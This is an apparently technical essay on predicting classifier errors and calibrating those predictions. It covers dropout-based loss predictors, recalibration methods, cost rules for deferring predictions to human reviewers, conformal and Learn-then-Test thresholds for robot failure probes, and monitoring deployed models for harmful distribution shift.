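$$L = \max\big(0,\; g-(m+s)+\xi\big) + \max\big(0,\; (m-s)-g+\xi\big)$$

The margin $\xi$ moves both limits inwards. If $m = 0.8$, $s = 0.2$ and $\xi = 0.05$, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.0, but the penalty is zero only between 0.65 and 0.95. An estimate of 0.8 therefore incurs no penalty, while an estimate of 1.3 incurs a penalty of 1.3 − 1.0 + 0.05 = 0.35.

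The penalty behaves differently when the spread is smaller than the margin. With $s = 0.02$, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.82. The first term is positive for every estimate above 0.77, and the second for every estimate below 0.83. Between these values both terms are positive and add up to 0.06, which is the penalty's minimum. The penalty therefore has no gradient within 0.03 of $m$, so training does not move the estimate any closer to $m$.

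The constant 0.06 doesn't change which estimates are best. The flat region matters mainly for examples that the classifier fits well. If the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 99% on every pass, the loss is 0.01 and the spread is close to zero. Every estimate from 0 to about 0.06 then has the same penalty, although a loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of 94%.

A large spread widens the range of estimates that go unpenalized, but it does not raise the predicted loss. With $m = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, any estimate from 0.35 to 1.25 incurs no penalty. A user who wanted higher estimates for uncertain inputs would need a different target, such as $m+s$.

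### What the penalty teaches the predictor

Dropout calibration preserves the scale of the losses, but it does not train the predictor to output the expected loss. Outside the flat region, the penalty grows linearly with the error, so, like absolute error, it pulls predictions toward the median loss rather than the mean.

Suppose the predictor cannot tell ten images apart. Nine have a loss of 0.05 with a spread of 0.02, and the tenth is a confident error with a loss of 5 and a spread of 1. For each of the nine, the predictor's training penalty is flat for estimates between 0.02 and 0.08. The tenth image pulls the shared estimate up to 0.08, where it stops because any further increase would add nine times as much penalty on the other images as it would remove on the tenth. Squared error would instead give the expected loss of 0.545. With an estimate of only 0.08, the error-prone group would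 rank below a safe image with a steady loss of 0.3. Pairwise ranking can make the same mistake.

The mean $m$ is also the classifier's loss under dropout, which may differ from its loss in use. Suppose two passes assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the correct class. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so $m$ is 1.20. If the user averages the two probabilities, the correct class gets 50% and the loss is 0.69. Estimates that match $m$ would be too high for that user. Switching dropout off would change the loss again, so the user should check the estimates against the version of the classifier that will run.

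In joint training, as with squared error, a gradient that passes through $m$ pushes the classifier's loss up towards any estimate that is too high. Passing the gradient through $s$ would also push the classifier towards less consistent predictions. Treating $m$ and $s$ as constants prevents both effects.

### Matching intervals to labels

Dropout calibration grew out of work on regression, where networks predict a number instead of a class. In *Building Calibrated Deep Models via Uncertainty Matching with Auxiliary Interval Predictors*, Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to give consistent estimates. A mean predictor estimates the number and its own uncertainty, while an interval predictor estimates how far above and below that prediction the true value might lie.

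The interval predictor's training loss has three parts. The main part is the gap between the desired coverage, such as 95%, and the share of true values inside the intervals:

$$\left|\,\alpha - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i-\delta_i^{l}\le y_i\le \hat y_i+\delta_i^{u}\big]\right|$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted number, $y_i$ is the true one, and $\delta_i^{l}$ and $\delta_i^{u}$ are the distances to the two ends of the interval. A count of values inside an interval changes in jumps, so the method replaces it with a steep but smooth curve. The second part compares half the interval's width with the actual error. The third keeps the intervals narrow, since a very wide interval would contain almost every value.

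The mean predictor then trains to fit the data and to match the intervals. In one version, it estimates a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so an interval 3.92 units wide should match a $\sigma$ of 1. The other version matches the distance between two predicted quantiles to the interval's width. The networks alternate, training for ten epochs each.

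In tests on six forecasting problems, the 95% intervals from this method had coverage within 1.1 percentage points of the target. Monte Carlo dropout was much less reliable. Its coverage was within 4 points of the target on three problems, but on bike rentals its intervals contained only 65% of the true values. A network that predicted its own variance, without interval matching, had coverage within 0.4 points of the target on bike rentals, although its forecasts were less accurate.

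The poor result for dropout is relevant to PRoFILE, which uses dropout to set the width of its intervals. Dropout measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are missing, not how noisy the data is, so there is no reason to expect its intervals to contain a stated share of true values.

#### Calibration-driven training

Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan (2019), in *Learn-By-Calibrating*, simplified the approach. Their interval predictor $\delta$ learns intervals for five coverage levels from 10% to 90%. The mean predictor no longer estimates its own uncertainty, but trains on a two-sided hinge with a margin $\tau$ of 0.05:

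$$\max\big(0,\;(\hat y-\delta)-y+\tau\big)+\max\big(0,\;y-(\hat y+\delta)+\tau\big)$$

This has the same form as the dropout calibration penalty, with $\delta$ in place of $s$. *Learn-By-Calibrating* adjusts the interval width $\delta$ until the intervals contain the right share of labelled examples. PRoFILE takes the width $s$ directly from the dropout passes without checking the intervals' coverage, so its "calibration" is weaker than the name suggests.

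On eight tabular datasets, Thiagarajan and colleagues reported calibration errors of 0.06 to 0.13 for their method, compared with 0.21 to 1.09 for Monte Carlo dropout. Some values exceed 1, so they appear to be sums over the five levels. The method's predictions were also more accurate than those of the dropout networks on all eight.

In *Calibrating Healthcare AI*, Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020) adapted this method to a classifier of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Intervals need numerical targets, so the researchers converted each label into logits, with 1 for the correct class and −2 for each of the others. After a softmax, the correct class has a probability of about 77%. They then trained a label predictor and an interval predictor in turn, with a target coverage of 70%.

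Accuracy was 73.9% with calibration-driven training, compared with 67.7% for a deep network trained on the same image features with cross-entropy. Thiagarajan and colleagues also simulated sending the least confident 10% of cases to an expert who was always right. This raised accuracy to 80% with calibration-driven training and 74% with cross-entropy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave these last two figures in *Lab team studies calibrated AI and deep learning models* without mentioning that they include the expert's answers.

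Deferring cases raised accuracy by about six points for both networks. Calibration-driven training therefore produced a better classifier, but these figures give little evidence that the classifier was better at identifying its own mistakes.

Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues later used the method for chest X-rays in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2022). Their system alters an image until the classifier's diagnosis changes, which can show what the diagnosis depends on. It succeeded for 87% of 500 test images, compared with 80% for an ensemble of five networks and 73% for Monte Carlo dropout. This is evidence that the intervals help generate explanations, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted losses are right.

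### PRoFILE's comparison and shift tests

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared dropout calibration with pairwise ranking on six datasets: small images of digits, four sets of tabular data and CIFAR-10. For each test input, they hid the features that PRoFILE rated most important and measured how far the log-odds of the prediction fell. If the probability falls from 90% to 50%, for example, the log-odds fall by 2.2. A larger fall means that PRoFILE better identified the features the classifier depended on.

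The two objectives performed similarly on every dataset, and both beat established explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only 50 test images. More importantly, the test depends only on the order of the predicted losses, because PRoFILE uses them to rank features. Multiplying every predicted loss by ten would not change the result. The comparison therefore can't show whether dropout calibration gets the scale right, which in principle is its main advantage over ranking.

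Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested whether the predicted losses respond to unfamiliar data:

- *From MNIST to USPS.* They trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and applied the predictor to USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. Among images of the digit 8, those with the lowest predicted losses looked like typical MNIST examples. Those with the highest showed styles of writing not found in MNIST.
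- *Corrupted CIFAR-10.* They trained on clean photographs and tested on five kinds of corruption. The average predicted loss over 500 images rose at every step as the corruption became more severe.

The paper does not specify which objective the predictor used in these two tests, though it does specify ranking for a separate demonstration on small digit images and dropout calibration for examples of explanations on USPS and corrupted CIFAR-10. The shift results therefore support PRoFILE's loss predictors in general, but not dropout calibration in particular.

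Average predicted losses that rise with corruption are also weak evidence that the predictions have the right scale. Suppose severe corruption raised the true average loss from 0.3 to 2.5 but the predicted loss only from 0.3 to 0.6. The predictions would still rise at every step, yet a user who relied on them would accept far too many wrong answers. A test of self-calibration would have to compare predicted and true losses at each level of corruption. A test of failure detection would also have to check whether misclassified images had higher predicted losses than the others, since the average can rise even if they don't.

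Researchers from the same group returned to ranking in *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2021). When they trained a loss estimator on skin-lesion images with squared error, it predicted roughly the average loss for every image. They used pairwise ranking instead and described the resulting uncertainties as well calibrated. However, they tested only the classifier's accuracy and its ability to recognise unfamiliar images, and training on rank order does nothing to put predicted losses on the right scale.

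*Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses a ranking-trained predictor for a task where the scale of the predicted losses matters. The system generates altered images and penalises the difference between each image's predicted loss and a chosen target loss. With such a predictor, a target of 0.1 does not mean a true loss of 0.1. Dropout calibration could in principle make the target easier to interpret.

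### Consistency and correctness

A predicted loss is *consistent* with the classifier if it agrees with quantities computed from the classifier. It is *correct* if it agrees with the expected loss on new inputs. During training, dropout calibration combines the two, because the label determines $m$. In use there is no label, so the user cannot compute $m$ or $s$ and has no interval to check the estimate against.

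Suppose a classifier assigns a new photograph "bear" probabilities of 98.8%, 99.0% and 99.2% on three dropout passes, with the remaining probability on "ape". The true losses depend on which animal the photograph shows.

| Correct label | Losses on the three passes | Mean $m$ | Spread $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.012, 0.010, 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Ape | 4.42, 4.61, 4.83 | 4.62 | 0.17 |

The classifier's outputs are the same in both cases and vary by only 0.4 percentage points under dropout, so dropout doesn't reveal the error if the animal is an ape. If this were a labelled training photograph of an ape, the penalty would correctly push the estimate towards 4.62. For a new photograph, the predictor can return a high loss only if it detects a pattern in the hidden layers that was associated with such errors in training.

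This is harder when the classifier makes few errors on its training data, as with the CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues. A predictor could then be consistent with the classifier on the training images but predict losses that are far too low on new ones. Dropout raises some training losses, but there is no reason to expect them to match losses on new data. The direct remedy is to freeze the classifier and compute $m$ and $s$ on labelled examples outside its training set.

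Without labels in the objective, the error predictor would be trained only to agree with the classifier's probabilities. In the example, the classifier gives "bear" 99%, so the self-entropy estimate of the loss is about 0.06, and the error predictor would learn to return 0.06 too. Its predictions would be consistent with the classifier but no better than the classifier's own estimate, so it would miss the same confident errors.

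### Recalibration on held-out labels

A user with labelled held-out data can restore the scale of an error predictor more directly. The user runs the classifier and the error predictor on these examples, pairs each predicted score with the true loss, and fits a curve that converts scores into losses. This also works for a predictor trained by ranking, because the fit only requires scores that order the examples roughly by loss.

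Isotonic regression is a common choice. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, by averaging neighbouring losses that are in the wrong order. Suppose five images, listed from the lowest score to the highest, have true losses of 0.1, 0, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.0. The first two losses are in the wrong order, and so are the last two, so the method replaces both losses in each pair with their average. The converted scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.5. A real application would use many more images to make each average a reasonable estimate of the expected loss.

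This has two advantages over dropout calibration. It learns averages, so rare large losses count in full, and it uses losses on examples the classifier did not train on. But like any order-preserving recalibration, it can't improve a poor ranking. Choosing a refusal threshold with a statistical guarantee also requires held-out labels, so a careful user will often have to collect them anyway.

Recalibration can also correct the classifier's own probabilities, from which the user can compute the self-entropy estimate. Temperature scaling does this with a single parameter, while more recent methods use more flexible objectives. *h-calibration* (2025), for example, measures calibration errors over many overlapping ranges of predicted probability and trains a recalibration model to reduce their weighted average.

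All these methods assume that the labelled data resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that the standard procedure fits the temperature on labelled data from the familiar distribution, but neural networks become even more overconfident when the distribution shifts. A correction that was right for the familiar data can then be too small.

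### Calibrating the classifier during training

Another option is to train the classifier so that its probabilities are better calibrated from the start. Calibration and accuracy are independent, as *ESD* (2023) notes, so the training objective has to include both. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an "unknown" class to the classifier's output. For one training example, their loss is

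$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\big[\,t\log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\log p_{\text{unk}}\,\big]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{\text{unk}}$ that of the unknown class. The factor in front gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right with high confidence. The target $t$ starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the classifier's recent values of $p_y$, so it falls for examples that remain difficult. The penalty weight $\beta$ is the amount by which the most likely wrong class exceeds the unknown class, or zero if it does not.

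Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 20% to the correct class, 70% to a wrong class and 10% to the unknown class, with $t = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 2$. Then $\beta$ is 0.6 and the loss is 1.00. If the classifier moves 30 percentage points from the wrong class to the unknown class, both have 40%, $\beta$ is zero and the loss falls to 0.82, even though the correct class still has only 20%.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy training, with and without recalibration on held-out labels. Vector scaling is like temperature scaling but adjusts each class separately. The table shows the expected calibration error on test data.

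| Data and network | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | With vector scaling | Socrates Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Food photographs (Food-101), ResNet-34 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.2% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.2% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
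| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Networks trained with Socrates Loss were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy in five of the six cases, with accuracy within one percentage point. But recalibrating an ordinary network takes little compute and did at least as well in most cases. Socrates Loss clearly beat both scaling methods only on Food-101. It was more useful for fine-tuning a pretrained transformer, where it reached 91.8% accuracy, while cross-entropy training was unstable and averaged 71.0%.

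Training-time calibration also needed held-out labels, because Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used validation data to choose $\gamma$ and how fast $t$ changes. Vector scaling lowered the calibration error of the Socrates networks in four of the six cases in the table, while temperature scaling raised it in all six. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute the increase to temperature scaling being designed for overconfident networks, but this explanation is incomplete because a temperature below 1 can correct underconfidence.

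The expected calibration error evaluates only the probability of the predicted class. Estimating the cross-entropy loss requires good probabilities for the other classes too, so a low calibration error does not guarantee accurate predicted losses. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues leave open how well their method works under distribution shift.

*Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2024) addresses confident errors more directly. Its method, EUAT, first trains a classifier normally, then continues with batches containing equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified examples. It computes the entropy of each prediction from several dropout passes. It adds this entropy to the cross-entropy loss for correct predictions, to reward confidence, and subtracts it for wrong ones, to reward uncertainty. In effect, EUAT trains the classifier's uncertainty to reflect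 its errors, whereas dropout calibration uses the spread as it is.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on the same images with added noise. None of the methods had been trained on the noisy images. The table shows how well each method's uncertainty separates right from wrong answers, measured by the area under the curve.

| Method | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 67.6% |
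| Recalibration with isotonic regression | 89.3% | 55.3% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| Separate error predictor (DEUP) | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| EUAT | 92.1% | 79.6% |

Recalibration on clean labels improved the result on clean images but made it much worse on noisy ones. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers themselves, because the recalibrated one misclassified 61.9% of the noisy images, compared with 53.9% for the ordinary one. EUAT had the best result on both sets and misclassified 48.9% of the noisy images.

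The separate error predictor, which used the method of Lahlou and colleagues, performed close to chance even on clean images. It learned from a validation set of only a tenth of the data, on which an accurate classifier makes few mistakes. EUAT also needs enough errors to learn from, and Mendes and colleagues found that its gains were largest where the classifier was less accurate. EUAT learns from errors on clean images, so its good result on noisy images shows that the uncertainty it learned can carry over to one kind of shift, but not that it will carry over to others.

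## Setting the rule for refusing a prediction

An error predictor estimates the error for each input, and the user has to set the threshold above which a person takes over. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral. How the user finds it depends on whether the estimates are calibrated.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_E$, referring an input to a person costs $C_R$, and the person is always right. If the classifier has a chance $q$ of being wrong, accepting its answer costs $qC_E$ on average. Referring the input costs $C_R$ whatever the classifier would have answered. Referral is therefore cheaper when

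$$q > \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

If a pathologist's reading costs 1 and a wrong diagnosis costs 20, the threshold for refusing a prediction is an error probability of 1/20, or 0.05. Accepting the classifier's answer has an expected cost of 1.6 for an image with an 8% chance of error and 0.4 for an image with a 2% chance, so only the first should go to the pathologist. This is a form of Chow's rule from 1957, which Rabanser presents with a cost of 1 for an error and a fixed cost for a refusal.

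The simple rule assumes that the pathologist is always right. If the pathologist would instead misread the image with probability $h$, the expected cost of referral is $C_R + hC_E$ and the threshold rises to $C_R/C_E + h$. With $h = 0.02$, the threshold would be 0.07. Images that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for the pathologist, so referring them may help less than the simple rule implies.

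Errors can also differ in cost. If a missed tumour costs 20 and a false alarm costs 4, the threshold is 0.05 when the classifier predicts "no tumour" and 0.25 when it predicts "tumour". With many classes, it is simpler to have the error predictor estimate the expected cost directly and refer the input when the estimate exceeds $C_R$.

### When the estimates are on the wrong scale

The cost rule takes its threshold from the costs alone, so it works only if the classifier is wrong on 5% of the images with a predicted risk of 5%. If the predictor reports half the true risk, the rule refers only images with a true risk above 10%. For 1,000 images with true risks spread evenly between 5% and 10%, the hospital then accepts all the classifier's answers and makes about 75 errors at a cost of 1,500, compared with 1,000 for referring all the images.

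A predictor that doubles every risk causes the opposite mistake, referring images with true risks between 2.5% and 5%. Referring 1,000 images spread evenly over that range costs 1,000, while accepting the answers would have cost about 750.

Tuning the threshold on labelled validation data corrects for estimates that are all too low or too high by the same factor. If every estimate is half what it should be, the threshold with the lowest total cost is near 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the same images go to the pathologist. Tuning does not help if the distortion varies between groups. If the predictor reports half the true risk for one scanner but the correct risk for another, an estimate of 4% means a true risk of 8% on the first and 4% on the second, so no single threshold suits both.

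The threshold doesn't have to be tuned very precisely. Among 200 labelled images with risks near 5%, only about ten are misclassified, so the measured error rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size matters little because accepting and referring cost nearly the same close to the threshold. At a true risk of 6%, for example, accepting costs 1.2 on average and referring costs 1.

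Calibrated estimates are more convenient when circumstances change. If a shortage of pathologists doubles the cost of a reading, the threshold becomes 0.10, and the hospital can apply it without further tuning. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen note in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (2023) that uncalibrated scores require a new threshold each time the data shift significantly or someone retrains the model. Calibrated scores avoid this only if they stay calibrated after the change.

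### What a refusal rule gains and costs

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 inputs and gets 500 of them wrong. A failure detector refuses 1,000 inputs, including 300 of the errors. The user accepts the other 9,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, so the selective risk falls from 5% to 2.2%. However, the detector also needlessly refuses 700 correct answers. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which inputs to refuse, using the costs of 1 and 20 from above.

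| Rule | Refused | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 10,000 |
| Refuse at random | 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 5.0% | 10,000 |
| Refuse with the detector | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 2.2% | 5,000 |
| Refuse exactly the errors | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 500 |

The detector halves the total penalty for errors and refusals, even though 70% of the predictions it refuses are correct. Refusing a prediction lowers the expected penalty if the prediction has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, and the refused predictions are wrong 30% of the time on average. Refusing at random leaves the expected penalty unchanged, because the overall error rate happens to be 1 in 20 as well.

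Selective risk is an average, so it can improve even when extra refusals cost more than they save. If the user lowered the threshold to refuse another 500 inputs and caught 20 more errors, the referrals would cost 500 and save only 400. Selective risk would still fall from 2.2% to 2.1%, so a user who looked only at that figure would refuse too many inputs.

Sometimes the number of available reviewers limits how many predictions can be refused. A hospital whose pathologists can read 500 extra images a week can send them the 500 with the highest predicted risk of error, so the error predictor only needs to rank images well. But the hospital will still refer only 500 images in a week when the classifier makes three times as many mistakes as usual.

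### An invoice-processing system

Kivimäki and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to a system that the Finnish company Basware uses to read PDF invoices. Six image models each predict where the invoice number, date, subtotal, tax and total appear. If the system's confidence is high enough for all five fields, the invoice goes through automatically. Otherwise an employee checks it.

The researchers left the six models unchanged and added an error predictor that compares their outputs. For each field, a small convolutional network takes the six models' heatmaps, which show where each model located the field, and learns to predict whether the extracted value is right. Disagreement between the heatmaps suggests that the value may be wrong. A boosted-tree model (XGBoost) then uses 255 values, consisting of features from these networks and summary statistics, to predict whether all five fields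 are right. A final step calibrates this prediction on separate labelled invoices.

On held-out invoices, the new score raised the AUROC from 79.5% to 91.1%. With the threshold set to meet the precision Basware required in production, coverage rose from 65.6% to 73.2% with no increase in the error rate. The share of invoices needing manual checks would fall by about a fifth, from 34.4% to 26.8%. The extra processing takes about 0.1 seconds per invoice.

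The extraction system was already in production, but the gain is an estimate from about 24,000 stored invoices, not a measurement taken after the new score went live. The data included only single-page invoices with a known layout, which are probably easier than the full range of invoices. The new score also appears to have been compared with an older numerical score that Basware trusted less than a simple count of how many models agreed, so the gain over the company's actual rule could be different.

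Most of the extra coverage must come from better ranking, because recalibration alone would not have changed which invoices went through.

### Conformal thresholds

A threshold tuned on a small validation set can look better than it is, because the user picks the one that happened to do well. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on some error rate, usually the false-alarm rate. This is the share of successes that the detector wrongly flags. For a classifier, the procedure is:

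1. Collect $n$ labelled inputs that the classifier got right and that took no part in training.
2. Compute the error predictor's score for each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold and refuse inputs that score above it.

With 79 correct answers and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 72. A new correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 80 places in the ranking, and eight of them are above the threshold, so its chance of a false alarm is 8/80, or 10%. This holds however good or bad the error predictor is, provided that the inputs are exchangeable, which means that the new input could swap places with any calibration input without changing the probabilities.

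The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have collected. With only 79 examples, the rate for one threshold can easily be 7% or 13%. The guarantee also does not cover how many errors the predictor catches. A useless predictor would meet the same false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of the errors.

### Learn-then-Test and failure probes for robots

Learn-then-Test, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can guarantee several rates at once with a stated confidence. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The error predictor is a small recurrent network, or probe, that takes the model's hidden-layer values at each step and outputs a score estimating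 whether the task is about to fail. The system raises an alarm the first time this score reaches the threshold.

The user sets two targets. The false-alarm rate, the share of successful attempts with any alarm, should be at most $\alpha$. The early-detection rate, the share of failed attempts with an alarm no later than the mistake itself, should be at least $\beta$. The researchers then chose the threshold as follows:

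1. List 181 candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each threshold, count the false alarms among the successful calibration attempts and the missed or late detections among the failed ones.
3. For each count, compute how likely a result at least this good would be if the true rate only just missed its target. This is a p-value, and it comes from the binomial distribution. Keep the larger of the two, so that a threshold has to pass both tests.
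4. Test the thresholds in a fixed order from 40 starting points, and end each sequence at the first threshold that does not pass. To allow for the many tests, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1/40, or 0.0025.
5. Among the thresholds that pass, use the one with the highest early-detection rate on the calibration data. If none passes, decline to certify the targets.

If the calibration attempts are exchangeable with those in use, there is at least a 90% chance that every passing threshold meets both targets.

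The strict p-value requirement makes low false-alarm targets hard to certify with little data. Each run had between 66 and 90 successful calibration attempts. With 80, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean eight false alarms on average, but a threshold passes at the 10% target only if it causes at most one, because two would give a p-value of 0.011, which is too high. At a 20% target, a threshold can cause at most six false alarms, or 7.5% of the 80 attempts.

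Podolinsky and colleagues tested seven false-alarm targets in 14 simulated runs, each with different tasks held out. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. The last two columns show how often the certified rates held on tasks that were new to the probe.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs that declined | False-alarm target held, unseen tasks | Detection target held, unseen tasks |
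|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 14 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 6 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 4 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 4 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

At the 10% target, the method declined in every run. At the other targets it declined in four to seven runs, though the researchers' choice of detection targets ensured that it would decline in no more than half of the runs. The rates it certified are modest. A user who tolerates false alarms on 20% of successful attempts gets a guarantee of catching only 35% of failures in time.

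Both targets held in every certified run on new attempts at familiar tasks, but often failed to hold on unseen tasks because those attempts are not exchangeable with the calibration data. The calibration counts cover false alarms only on familiar tasks, so if an unfamiliar movement produces higher scores even when it succeeds, the same threshold causes more false alarms. At the 50% target, the average false-alarm rate was 31% on familiar tasks and 59% on unseen ones. The percentages for unseen tasks are rough because several runs shared the same held-out tasks.

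A conformal guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate, so many individual runs can exceed the target. On familiar tasks, conformal thresholds met their target in only 57–71% of runs, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a false sense of safety. But the average false-alarm rates were close to the targets or below them. At the 20% target, the average was 19.2%.

On unseen tasks, the same conformal thresholds met a 10% false-alarm target in half of the runs and higher targets in at most 21% of runs. Learn-then-Test did better partly because its thresholds are stricter, which leaves some room for distribution shift. The stricter thresholds also miss more failures. At the 20% target on unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test caught 37% of failures early, while the conformal threshold caught 62% but raised false alarms on 37% of successes.

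The two certified rates also give a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is right. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, this chance is at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

In the robot tests, where about 58% of attempts failed, targets of 20% and 35% gave a limit of 71%. If only 5% of attempts failed, the limit would be 8%. The cost rule would still justify acting on such alarms if a missed failure cost 20 times as much as an intervention, but most of the alarms could be false.

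### Deciding whether to keep using the classifier

The rules so far apply to one input at a time. A user may also have to decide whether the classifier is unsafe to use in a whole regime, such as a new scanner or a new group of patients. If it is, refusing more inputs is not enough, and the user may have to stop using the classifier or retrain it.

This decision can use evidence that is too weak for a single input. An estimate of 8% instead of 5% on one image means little, but an average of 8% over 2,000 images is hard to explain by chance. But averaging reduces only random error, so a predictor that understates every risk by half also understates the average by half.

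#### Averaging predicted errors

*Suitability Filter*, by Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), compares a user's unlabelled data with labelled test data. A logistic regression trained on labelled held-out examples estimates the chance that each answer is right, using signals such as softmax confidence and entropy. The filter averages these estimates over each dataset and tests whether accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" if the test rules out such a drop and "inconclusive" otherwise.

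Suppose the average estimate is 94% on 5,000 test images and 92% on the user's images, and the margin is three points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, 500 user images are too few to rule out a drop larger than the margin at the usual 5% significance level. With 2,000 images and the same two-point difference, the classifier would count as suitable. This rule requires the user to show that the classifier is good enough, which is safer than relying on a monitor that raises an alarm only after harm is proven.

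The filter needs labels only from the familiar source. On satellite images of land use, Pouget and colleagues detected every accuracy drop of more than 3%. But the averages equal the real accuracies only if the estimates are calibrated on both datasets. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this on the new data without assumptions about the shift, so they propose further quality checks and a larger safety margin.

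Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor inputs as they arrive. Because the user checks for an alarm repeatedly, an ordinary confidence interval would eventually give a false alarm by chance. They therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at the same time with a stated probability.

One statistic for detecting harmful shifts is the average predicted error. Another is the share of inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, chosen on labelled data so that most inputs above it actually have high errors. In tests with artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, the average detected 67% of harmful shifts, but 41% of its alarms were false. The share above the threshold detected 83%, with 11% false alarms.

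The error predictors in these tests were weak and explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors. A weak predictor can still rank most high-error inputs above low-error ones, even if its estimates are too large or too small. This makes counting more reliable than averaging, just as it makes a tuned threshold more reliable than the cost rule. The comparison between counting and averaging is inexact because each statistic had its own definition of a harmful shift. The count-based definition classed 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts as harmful, and the average-based one classed only 1,218. On US census data, with the same definition for both, the count detected 48% of harmful shifts and the average detected 1%.

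This method needs no labels after deployment. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that low-error inputs do not cross the threshold more often after deployment than they did in the labelled data. A shift that makes low-error inputs look risky would break that assumption, and the user could not detect this without labels.

#### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A small number of labels from the data in use removes the need for such an assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from a second model. Let $\ell$ be the classifier's true loss on an input and $\tilde\ell$ its loss if the second model's label were correct. At each step, with $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled inputs, the estimated average loss is

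$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde\ell \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(\ell - \eta\,\tilde\ell\big)$$

where $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the second model's labels imply an error rate of 4% on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs they imply 5%, but the true rate is 9%. The second model therefore understates the error rate by four points, and the corrected estimate is 8%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the second model is. A better second model makes it less noisy.

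The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower confidence limit. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit for the classifier's original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee covers the whole period of use and requires no assumption about the type of shift.

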